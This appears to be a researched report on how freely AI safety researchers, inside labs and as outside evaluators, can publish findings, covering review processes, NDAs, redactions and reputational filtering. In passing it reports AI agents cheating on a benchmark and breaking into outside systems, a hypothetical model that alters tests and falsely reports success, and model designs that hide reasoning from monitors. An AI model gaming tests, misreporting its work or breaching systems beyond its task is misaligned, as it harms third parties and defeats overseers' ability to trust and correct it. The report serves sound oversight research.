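# Publication freedom of AI safety researchers inside and outside frontier labs

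## What publication freedom is and who needs permission

Publication freedom is the extent to which a researcher can publish a finding in full and on time, without needing another party's permission or facing serious consequences. It is a practical problem in AI safety because a handful of companies build the most capable AI systems and hold most of the evidence about how those systems behave before release. Some researchers who study this evidence work for the companies. Others work for nonprofits or governments and see part of it on terms they negotiate with the companies. Many more see only what a paying customer sees.

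A frontier lab, or frontier developer, is a company that builds frontier AI systems; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is general-purpose and performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. Safety researchers study what harm these systems could do and whether anyone would notice in time. Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which people inside or outside the lab test a model before its public release and the developer reports the results and risks in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside groups tested how GPT-5, released in August 2025, handled long tasks on its own, whether it schemed or deceived, and how far it could help with laboratory work or cyberattacks.

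Tests of a finished model miss a lot, because companies use new models for their own coding and research well before customers get them. The standard example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version could not have caught this, since the trouble arose much earlier in development. The evidence was in records of internal use, which outsiders can read only if the company invites them to.

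An unfavorable finding can be expensive for the developer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. AI companies are also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock-market listings, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and investors read safety reports too. But a developer can badly want to know about a problem that it would rather not make public, because the finding is useful inside the company. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that government testers found and developers then fixed before release.

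Labs can have reasons other than embarrassment for withholding safety information. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of it would help attackers, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Withholding information because rivals could use it is commercial confidentiality. Withholding or softening a finding because it makes the company look bad is reputational filtering. Both can apply to the same passage. A person with knowledge of the labs' past dealings told Reuters that what labs consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

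### Four questions

Publication freedom comes apart into four questions, and a researcher can do well on some of them and badly on others.

1. Can the researcher learn the finding at all?
2. Can someone else stop publication?
3. Can someone else delay or edit it?
4. What does it cost to publish against the developer's wishes?

Arguments about evaluators' independence mostly concern a developer's power to veto or edit their publications, but a developer that withholds damaging records doesn't need that power. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organizations would assess its internal models. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the visiting teams and can choose which employees they speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of technical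 infeasibility, security or intellectual property. An evaluator may be free to report that information was withheld, but cannot report what it contained.

A contractual right of approval lets a developer stop an outside report from being published, while a right of redaction lets it have specified passages removed before the rest is published. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require testers to submit their work "for review and approval in writing" before any publication. As an example of redaction, METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed that OpenAI had asked it to cut a reference to a confidential draft from a published review. The cut was small and did not change the review's conclusions.

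Redaction is usually much milder than a veto. It comes close to one when a company removes the evidence for an alarming conclusion, because the company can then dismiss the conclusion. Evaluators therefore negotiate for the right to say publicly that the developer removed or refused something and how that limits the conclusions.

Nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements are also easy to confuse. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a promise not to reveal specified non-public information. A tester who has signed one cannot publish transcripts from an unreleased model, but can still call the company careless. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticize the company, whether or not the criticism uses confidential information. A former employee who has signed one cannot call the company careless, even if all the evidence came from newspapers.

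Researchers who defy a publication restriction may be sued, lose their jobs or have their accounts closed. Evaluators may also lose future invitations. Their need for the developer's future cooperation, called dependence on access, can discourage criticism even when no clause forbids it.

### Five positions

How a researcher fares on the four questions depends largely on where he or she stands in relation to the developer.

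- A lab employee works for the developer and sees its models, logs and training from the inside. Before publishing, the employee goes through pre-publication review, the employer's process for approving, changing, delaying or refusing a paper.
- An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's premises or systems while employed by another organization. In October 2026 six METR employees had company hardware, office space and broad internal access at Anthropic, though customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture stayed off limits, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.
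- An outside tester under an NDA receives a model, often before release, and runs its own tests on it. The developer may add extras: for GPT-5, OpenAI let several organizations read the model's raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers.
- A government institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under a voluntary agreement. It has a state behind it, but the developer can decline to take part.
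- A researcher who uses only public models buys access like any customer, or downloads a model that its developer has published. This researcher has no special agreement with the developer and no special view of its work.

These positions apply to projects more than to people. METR lists fifteen reports on models. It marks twelve as partnerships with the developer and three, all on the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, as having "No company involvement". Some arrangements fall between two positions. After the Hugging Face incident, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated on site at OpenAI, but only for six days over three visits.

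### One finding, five researchers

A hypothetical case shows how much the position matters. A developer uses a new, unreleased model to program the developer's own code. In 100 of 2,000 runs, the model breaks a rule, for instance by altering a test so that faulty code passes, and then tells staff that all went well. The finding is that the model conceals its misconduct in 5% of internal runs.

A lab employee on the monitoring team can count cases of model misbehavior, read the transcripts and ask colleagues what in the training might have caused them, so an outsider is unlikely to write a fuller account. But the employer decides whether and when the account is published and how it is worded, and an employee who publishes without permission risks being fired and perhaps sued.

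An embedded evaluator may get access to the same logs if they fall within the agreed scope, but the contract determines what the evaluator can publish. Reuters reported in October 2026 that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Under those terms, the evaluator should be able to publish the 5% figure, though perhaps without the transcripts. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to different terms with OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (13 November 2026), its staff will have access to at least one internal-only model but may not publish results about such models. Under these terms, the 5% figure would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the unredacted findings, but the public would not see it while the model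 stayed internal.

How an evaluator learned a figure can affect whether it may publish it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's account of its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. If an OpenAI employee told an Apollo researcher a figure such as "about 5%" in conversation, Apollo could publish it only if OpenAI formally attested to it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to attest to it, Apollo could say so.

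The outside tester under an NDA never sees the 2,000 runs. It can set its own traps and may catch the model hiding an offense, but this gives it only a rate on its own tests, which may be far from 5%. Under the terms in the 2025 excerpts, it would need OpenAI's written approval to publish even that rate. Those terms may be softening. In October 2026, OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information.

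The answers are less clear for a government institute. Some institutes have tested deeper access, including to chains of thought and internal documents, so a willing developer could show them the logs. But Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence what assessors publish and when. The developer might also publish the finding itself. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), which surveyed AI companies about their safety practices, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which leaves the choice to OpenAI.

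The researcher on public models can't learn anything about the model until the company releases it. Suppose the released model misbehaves for customers at the same 5% rate, which is a generous assumption because customers' tasks differ from the company's own. The researcher runs it on a machine that logs every action, and can catch a false report by checking it against the log. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, in 20 runs and about 95% in 60 runs. Measuring the rate precisely takes many more runs, since three cases in 60 would fit a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

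Outside researchers can publish their results without anyone's permission, but they still risk a suspended account or a legal threat. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop therefore wanted a safe harbor, a promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test models in good faith, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

The table below is a simplified scheme of these answers, on the terms known in November 2026. Actual contracts vary within every row.

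| Position | Can they learn of the 5%? | Can someone stop publication? | Can someone delay or edit it? | Cost of publishing anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab employee | Yes, if the job gives access to the logs | Yes, the employer | Yes, the employer | Job, possible lawsuit |
| Embedded evaluator | Probably, within the agreed scope | METR at Anthropic: no. Transluce at OpenAI: yes, while the model is internal-only | Yes, through redactions; the evaluator can usually report them | Breach of contract, loss of access |
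| Outside tester under an NDA | Only similar behavior in its own tests | Yes, under OpenAI's 2025 terms | Yes | Breach of contract, no further invitations |
| Government institute | Possibly, if the developer shares records | Unclear; terms are rarely public | Probably; developers can influence timing and content | Loss of voluntary cooperation |
| Researcher on public models | No; only similar behavior after release | No | No | Possible suspension or legal threat |

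In general, the positions in the table that can learn the most need the most permission to publish. At the extremes, the employee could give a full account but needs consent to publish any of it, while the researcher on public models could publish immediately but has nothing to publish about a model that stays inside the company. Credibility is a further problem, because companies' statements about their own systems draw on inside access but come with a conflict of interest, and outside assessors who are free of the conflict often lack the access, as Brundage and colleagues observe.

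Anthropic's arrangements of October 2026 do not fit that rule, because outside evaluators with more access have more freedom to publish. Reuters describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier make narrow investigations and need approval to publish, while those in the upper two see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Anthropic told Reuters that it requires approval only for new evaluators, while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. That is a sensible reason to be careful with newcomers, but it lets Anthropic decide when they no longer need approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, was reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report that autumn, and Anthropic said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

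## Review before publication inside frontier labs

A lab employee's paper must pass review inside the company before a journal or conference referee sees it. Google's review is unusually well documented. In 2020 employees described it to Reuters, whose report ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). In 2025 Google DeepMind scientists described stricter rules to the Financial Times. Both accounts have gaps, and Google may have changed its rules since.

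### How a paper gets out

The first four steps below come from the 2020 account and the fifth from reports of the 2025 one.

1. The researcher picks a subject. If Google classed the subject as sensitive, it wanted the researcher to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing it. A project that dies here leaves no draft, and nobody outside is likely to hear of it.
2. Company reviewers read the draft. In Google's standard review they looked for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets, and could ask for cuts.
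3. If the subject is sensitive, the draft goes through a further round. Here reviewers can object to the tone of a paper as well as to its facts.
4. A senior manager can step in late. At Google one did so shortly before a paper's publication.
5. Managers approve the paper, hold it or refuse it. At DeepMind in 2025, researchers needed several approvals, some papers waited up to six months, and others never came out.

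A short delay at any of these steps can become a long one because each large machine-learning conference takes submissions only once a year. Authors who miss a deadline by a week may wait months for the next suitable one.

It is unclear which of the 2020 steps still apply. Google merged Google Brain, its other big AI research group, into DeepMind in 2023, and the 2025 reports are about the merged lab.

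### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Three employees told Reuters that Google's extra round of review began in June 2020. It covered dozens of sensitive subjects, including face analysis, bias in Google's own services, and the categorization of people by race, gender or politics. The oil industry, China, insurance and systems that recommend web content were also on the list. Google explained on an internal webpage that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Companies rarely say so openly that reputation is one of their reasons for reviewing a scientist's draft.

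In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. The best documented case involved a paper on recommender systems, the software that chooses what a YouTube user sees next. A senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. Reuters saw a draft that raised concerns about "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results". In the published version, the authors wrote instead that such systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". Both statements may well be true, since engineers can tune a recommender either way, but a reader of the published paper would not see the warning. The authors also removed every reference to Google products.

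The evidence on the other two papers is thinner and comes largely from unnamed people. One told Reuters that company reviewers had asked for a softer account of Google Translate's mistakes. Another described a draft showing that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. The draft warned that this might infringe copyright or violate European privacy law. After more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, the paper came out without that warning.

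That last cut had some justification, because computer scientists are not privacy lawyers and a plaintiff could quote an employee's legal opinion against the company. The paper also kept its central finding. But as far as Reuters could establish, none of the three changes protected a trade secret, and the standard review already checked for trade secrets.

Google went further with a paper by Timnit Gebru, who co-led a 12-person AI ethics team with Margaret Mitchell. The paper argued that AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalized groups. Gebru says Google ordered her not to publish it and fired her in December 2020 after she questioned the order. Google says it accepted her resignation and made it take effect sooner. Jeff Dean, the Google executive who defended the decision, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing work underway to reduce them.

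An ordinary referee might make Dean's complaint, but would normally expect the authors to add the missing discussion and resubmit. Refusing publication is a much more severe response to the same fault. Mitchell applied a similar standard, calling it "censorship" if a company blocks suitable research on grounds that high-quality peer review would not support. Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review, so the case is better evidence of Google's power to refuse publication than of how the new procedure worked.

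Dean also said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. That makes a general ban on awkward subjects implausible, but it doesn't show how many of those papers were changed in the way the recommender paper was. He promised to improve the review process, saying that too many checks can become "cumbersome". Faster approvals would address that problem but not Mitchell's complaint, which was about the grounds on which a company may refuse publication.

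### The DeepMind embargo

By 2025, competition had changed Google's concerns about publishing research. In 2017, Google researchers had published the transformer, the neural-network design on which OpenAI built its GPT models. Google was late to profit from it, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* reports that a current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the lab publishing such a design today.

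On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times published an account of DeepMind's publication restrictions that drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, including a six-month embargo on material the company considers strategic. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) adds that researchers needed several approvals, and that three former scientists described a reluctance to release work that could help competitors or show Gemini, Google's main model, as weaker than its rivals.

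DeepMind reportedly held back papers for different reasons. Some contained sensitive information about Gemini, an ordinary trade-secret concern. Others compared Gemini unfavorably with competing models. Competitors would probably have learned little from these comparisons, since anyone can buy access to the public models and run the same tests. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind also blocked some work on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing "hostile". If that is right, the rules blocked at least some security research that contained no Google secrets.

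DeepMind replied that it still shares a lot of research and remains committed to advancing the field while balancing strategic and competitive interests. It also acknowledged that its policy had changed. The reply does not refute the main claim, and the dispute is mostly about whether the new balance is reasonable. The restrictions can seriously harm researchers, who build their careers on publications. One anonymous scientist called a ban on publishing a "career killer", and some researchers gave the restrictions as a direct reason for leaving.

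Anonymous accounts of an employer deserve some caution, especially when they come from people who have left. But a month earlier, Nicholas Carlini had made a similar complaint under his own name in *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), which explained why he was leaving DeepMind after seven years at Google. He studies how to attack machine-learning systems and extract private data from them, work closely related to safety research. He wrote that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" than when he joined, and that he had only managed to publish by forcing his way through, regardless of the rules. He blamed the lab's leadership and praised his own managers.

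Carlini was leaving for Anthropic, a competitor, and he declined to describe particular cases, so nobody can check whether the obstacles a given paper met in review were justified. Still, his post is the best public evidence that DeepMind's stricter review applied to security and privacy work as well as to methods for improving models.

### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta tightened its publication rules in 2025. Two people told The Information that Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) would have to put its work through an additional review before publishing it. Six people said some members saw this as restricting a freedom they had previously had. Meta wanted the lab to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded FAIR, mused to colleagues about quitting as its chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun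 reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* gives two causes, the new rules and the appointment of a different chief scientist for Meta's new superintelligence group.

A Meta spokesperson answered that "we have not prevented researchers from publishing", as quoted in heise's *FAIR*. That is compatible with everything the employees described, since an extra review can slow or change papers without preventing their publication. FAIR also did general AI research, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Meta treats safety findings.

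Public accounts of OpenAI mostly concern its handling of information, which affects researchers long before they have a paper to submit. In August 2026 Mikita Balesni, an OpenAI safety researcher, helped write a proposal that AI companies should avoid certain opaque model designs. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, he told the Wall Street Journal that he got authorization to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and sent Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed. OpenAI has since fired Balesni and two colleagues for mishandling sensitive information, which they deny. So at OpenAI even an informal exchange about a policy idea could need permission and editing.

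Anthropic comes closest to a stated division between safety and commercial work. Before joining, Carlini spent more than twenty hours talking to people there, from co-founders to junior researchers. He came to believe that Anthropic publishes its safety work, which it treats as research, but not its work on training better models and designing products, which it treats as business. This was one recruit's impression in March 2025, and he qualified it with "as far as I can tell." He also acknowledged that he had received special assurances that others might not get.

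### The case for review

Labs have a good reason to review their researchers' papers before publication, because those researchers see material that outsiders do not. Without review, a lab would probably let fewer people see unreleased models, training data and records of internal incidents, and safety researchers would lose a lot as a result. A total exemption for safety papers might therefore leave researchers freer to publish but with less material to write about.

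The more specific arguments apply very unevenly to safety work. The first is about protecting trade secrets. Capability papers, which explain how to make models stronger or cheaper, are often valuable to competitors because training runs are expensive and a rival who reads which design worked can skip the failures. Most safety findings are measurements of behavior, and knowing that a competitor's model conceals misconduct in 5% of internal runs does not help anyone build a better model.

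Some safety research also has commercial value. For example, a training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so a lab could sincerely call the method a commercial secret. By contrast, Carlini reports that people at Anthropic told him safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, because everyone needs it and nobody yet knows how to achieve it.

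Secrecy about capabilities can also improve safety. If labs publish fewer ways to make models stronger, weaker competitors take longer to catch up, and there may be more time to understand existing models. But secrecy also harms science. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and more than 2 million researchers have used its second version. This is a strong objection to a broad embargo, but a weaker one to an embargo that covers only the training of commercial chatbots. The reports do not show how broadly DeepMind interprets "strategic".

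Safety papers are the main concern when reviewers check for dangerous details. A paper showing that a model will help with a cyberattack may include the prompts that make it help. Removing the prompts, or holding the paper until engineers have fixed the weakness, protects the public. But this justifies delaying the paper only until the fix is ready, and cutting only the dangerous part. It doesn't justify removing the finding that the model helped, or blocking a paper because it might offend a competitor.

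Privacy matters most when researchers study how people use a model, because transcripts of real conversations can identify customers who never agreed to appear in a paper. Here too, reviewers can usually solve the problem by asking for totals or invented examples. In the review of Google's 2020 paper on memorized data, by contrast, the researchers had to drop the point that exposing personal data might be illegal. That cut did not protect the people whose data the model exposed.

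Internal review can also catch mistakes. An alarming result may come from a broken test, and colleagues with access to the training records can often spot this when a journal referee could not. This applies equally to safety and capability papers, and is perhaps the best reason for a safety researcher to welcome review. However, it supports review by other scientists, because lawyers and public relations staff, whom Google brought into its 2020 procedure, are poorly placed to find a statistical error.

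### Whether safety papers escape the embargoes

Frontier labs still publish safety papers. In 2026 DeepMind's AGI safety team, which works on extreme risks from advanced AI, summarized nearly two years of its research in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI risk. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it detects misaligned behavior in its own models. In its statement on the dismissals, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company cited its papers on monitoring models and the tests it had released for others to use.

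These lists rule out a blanket embargo on safety research. They cannot show that safety research is exempt from restrictions, because they omit the papers the labs refused and don't record how long each published paper waited or what its authors had to remove. Carlini made the same point about his own record, saying that to an outsider he might have seemed to be "publishing just fine". Testing for an exemption would require the number of papers staff submitted for review, the number managers refused and the typical delay, each broken down by safety and capability work. None of the accounts from DeepMind, Meta or OpenAI gives those figures.

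System cards and similar safety reports provide a second, rougher check, because companies have publicly promised some of this material and outsiders can notice when it is late. In 2025 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust over its delayed safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They asked Google to commit to a set timeline for publishing safety evaluations of every future release. That year OpenAI declined to publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model because OpenAI's reasoning models outperformed it on many benchmarks. Critics also faulted Meta's report on Llama 4 for being too short.

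The gaps show that a company's signed pledge does not guarantee that its release schedule will include safety information. They do not show that commercial secrecy was the cause. Google may simply have been slow, and OpenAI gave a reason unrelated to secrecy.

Labs probably treat safety papers more leniently than capability papers. The reported embargo targeted strategic material, Meta's extra review was meant to keep research from competitors, and few safety measurements are obviously strategic or useful to competitors. But Carlini's experience suggests that DeepMind had no real exemption for safety papers in 2025, as do the reports of blocked vulnerability papers. Delay alone can also do damage, because a company might replace a model during a six-month embargo on a warning about it, and nobody outside would have examined the new model.

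Resigning does not necessarily free researchers to speak. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag* reports that some of DeepMind's British contracts barred staff from criticizing Google for life, but that Google told staff on 30 October 2026 that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

### When the finding depends on a secret

The hardest papers to review are those whose safety result follows from a confidential training method or model design. The current example in 2026 is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a human or another model reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works, looking for signs of bad intentions. In a 2025 paper that Balesni co-led, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, the researchers called such monitoring a "rare glimpse into how AI agents make decisions" and argued for preserving it.

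According to Hindustan Times, some AI-company employees discussed models over the summer of 2026 that could reason for longer while writing down fewer of their steps. The same design feature might make such a model both more capable and harder to monitor, so it would be both a commercial secret and a safety problem.

Suppose a lab compares its old and new model designs by planting 100 acts of sabotage among a model's tasks and using a monitor to find them from the model's written reasoning. The monitor catches 90 with the old design and 60 with the new one. The safety team writes a paper, and the reviewers object to any description of the new design.

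The team could publish the two figures and say only that the newer model was harder to monitor. Readers would learn something important about that company, but they would not learn that the design was the cause. A competitor considering the same design could most use that warning. The team could instead repeat the experiment on a small model with a public design. That works well for many safety questions but not for this one, because the experiment has to test the secret design. Or the lab could hold the paper until other companies found the design themselves, but by then some of them would be using it.

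Removing secrets weakens a policy proposal less than it weakens a measurement. Balesni and Greenblatt could both argue that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning from people, because the argument depends on a property of the model and not on how engineers achieve it. This suggests that reviewers could reasonably compromise on papers by letting authors name the property and its measured effect on monitoring while withholding the engineering. Competitors would get the warning without learning how to build the design, although even knowing that such a design works would tell them where to look.

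On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but also raised concerns about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. A lab can therefore have a genuine safety reason, as well as a commercial one, for keeping a design secret.

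Outside evaluators face the same restriction. Anthropic withholds model architectures from METR because it sees a high risk of leaks, and OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact the evidence behind a conclusion, according to Mowshowitz. In the sabotage example, an outsider under either arrangement might confirm that the monitor's catch rate fell from 90 to 60 but be unable to tell the public why.

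## Reputational filtering and how to tell it from confidentiality

Most studies of an unreleased model contain something private, so a lab that withholds an unfavorable one can usually cite confidentiality. One way to check this claim is to ask whether the lab would have released the same technical detail with a flattering result. If so, the decision was reputational filtering. If it would have withheld the detail either way, confidentiality is a sufficient explanation.

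The test works because a rival learns as much from a trade secret in a flattering paper as in an embarrassing one. Suppose OpenAI had developed the hypothetical model that conceals its misconduct in 5% of 2,000 internal runs. It could hardly call that figure a trade secret on the grounds that it reveals how the company uses its models, because OpenAI has published the same kind of figure when it was favorable. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's summary of the safety tests on GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, the company's coding agent.

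Some bad results are more dangerous to publish than good ones, because attackers can use a prompt that makes a model help them but not one that fails. In those cases, a fair test is whether the lab would publish the finding without the prompt. Reviewers may also ask for extra evidence when a result is surprising, as long as they do the same for surprising good results.

A company that never publishes anything about its internal runs would pass the test because it treats good and bad results alike, but the public would still learn nothing about those runs.

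### Three cases

DeepMind reportedly held back papers because they compared Gemini unfavorably with its rivals. If the reports are right, this is a clear case of reputational filtering, because Google does not consider such comparisons secret. It publishes tables of Gemini's scores beside its competitors' when it launches a model.

Anthropic had a much better reason to withhold transcripts in July 2026. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week and withheld the rest for the time being to protect the organizations. That reason is plausible because a transcript of a break-in can contain the victim's passwords and reveal unfixed weaknesses.

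Anthropic's choice of transcript supports this explanation because it does not favor flattering transcripts over embarrassing ones. The transcript it promised to release shows Claude building a malicious software package, which went on to run on 15 real systems. The withheld transcripts include the run that reflects best on the company, in which its newest model realized that its target was real and stopped. They also include the four that reflect worst on it, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that the target was real and kept going.

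The design of OpenAI's Astra model is harder to judge. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) explains the technique, called recurrent depth or a looped transformer. A normal reasoning model passes text through all its layers, writes down a step, reads it back and continues. In a looped model, a block of layers feeds its output back into itself several times before the model writes anything, so part of the reasoning never appears as text. OpenAI had not announced that Astra used this technique when The Information reported it, two days before the model's release.

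OpenAI would probably have kept Astra's looped design quiet even if looping had made the model easier to monitor. According to Kahn, studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, and a competitor would want to know about that whatever the effect on safety. So far, the secrecy looks like commercial confidentiality.

But once the story was out, OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Outsiders could not check this reassuring detail about the secret design without knowing how much looping Astra does. Pachocki, the chief scientist, promised to share more about the architecture later. A company can reasonably reassure people after a leak without publishing its design, so the selective reply does not prove much. It would help to know whether OpenAI had planned, before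 the leak, to tell the public that part of Astra's reasoning was hidden.

### OpenAI's economic research team

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. WIRED relied on four sources, according to Futurism's *Closed Book*, and at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) identifies one as Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. WIRED's sources did not name the other.

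Cunningham wrote in an internal farewell message that the team faced a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Futurism paraphrases him as saying that the team was acting like a propaganda arm, which is a stronger charge than the words eWeek quotes. The message is the best evidence in the case because he wrote it to colleagues who knew the team's work. However, it reached the public through unnamed people, and the quoted words describe pressure on the team. Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* identifies a paper that OpenAI refused or rewrote.

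After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered the concerns in an internal message. He said that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world as well as studying it, but he did not argue that the company should avoid hard subjects. An OpenAI spokesperson publicly denied that the company suppressed research. He said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team's analysis was rigorous and covered disruptions as well as benefits.

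The spokesperson's answer does not settle the matter, because a company can expand a team and still filter its results. Kwon's argument is stronger. A company that warns of job losses may have a duty to help deal with them, much as Google's Jeff Dean wanted papers on AI's harms to discuss work on reducing them. But if that duty delays unfavorable papers, it should also apply to favorable ones. Under Chatterji, the team published a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day, which may also lead employers to cut jobs.

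The test would need two studies with similar data and opposite results, and the public has only a flattering one. Without an unflattering study to compare it with, reputational filtering is a reasonable suspicion here but not an established fact. According to Gizmodo, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who built his reputation on damage control for politicians and companies. This makes filtering more plausible, because a research manager who answers to such an executive has an obvious reason to worry about how a finding will look.

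It is unclear how far this applies to safety research, because the work was in economics and safety researchers may report to different managers. A missing safety report can also attract attention, as Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro did, whereas a study of job losses has no expected release date.

In other respects, filtering safety findings would be more tempting and more harmful than filtering findings about jobs. A model that hides its mistakes is one company's product, while no single company is to blame for AI's effect on employment. Economists elsewhere can study job losses using public employment data even if OpenAI publishes nothing on the subject, but outsiders may have no way to repeat a suppressed study of a model that only the lab's own staff can use.

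### Why Miles Brundage left

Miles Brundage, who later co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. He had led its policy research and then advised its executives on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work. He gave his reasons for leaving under his own name, so his account is easier to weigh than anonymous ones.

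In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its outputs "from so many different angles", that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he thought important. He also left because he wanted to be less biased about the industry, and to be seen as less biased, and because he felt he had already done much of what he set out to do at the company. He wrote that he could not easily say which reason mattered most. Gizmodo later reported that he left because the publishing constraints had "become too much". The phrase is his, but the constraints were only one of his reasons.

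Brundage had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication policy and thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, though they had become too tight for him. He described no blocked paper and did not accuse the company of hiding bad news. His post is therefore good evidence that review at a famous company can wear down a senior researcher, but weaker evidence that OpenAI filtered findings to protect its reputation.

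Brundage, like Cunningham, did not work on testing models. He thought policy researchers more often had reason to leave the industry than safety and security researchers did. That fits the kind of work they do, since a policy paper can commit the company to a position on regulation, which a measurement of a model usually does not do.

Before he left, OpenAI offered his new organization funding, free API access to its models and early access to unreleased ones, without requiring that it review the results before publication. On those terms, he could have published more freely about OpenAI from outside than he had as an employee. When he wrote the post, he had not decided whether to accept, because the support might compromise his independence or appear to.

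### Findings that labs published against their own interest

Labs also publish findings that make them look bad, sometimes in embarrassing detail. Such a publication is weaker evidence against filtering if the finding would have come out anyway, because a company gains little by hiding something that a victim or a journalist is about to reveal.

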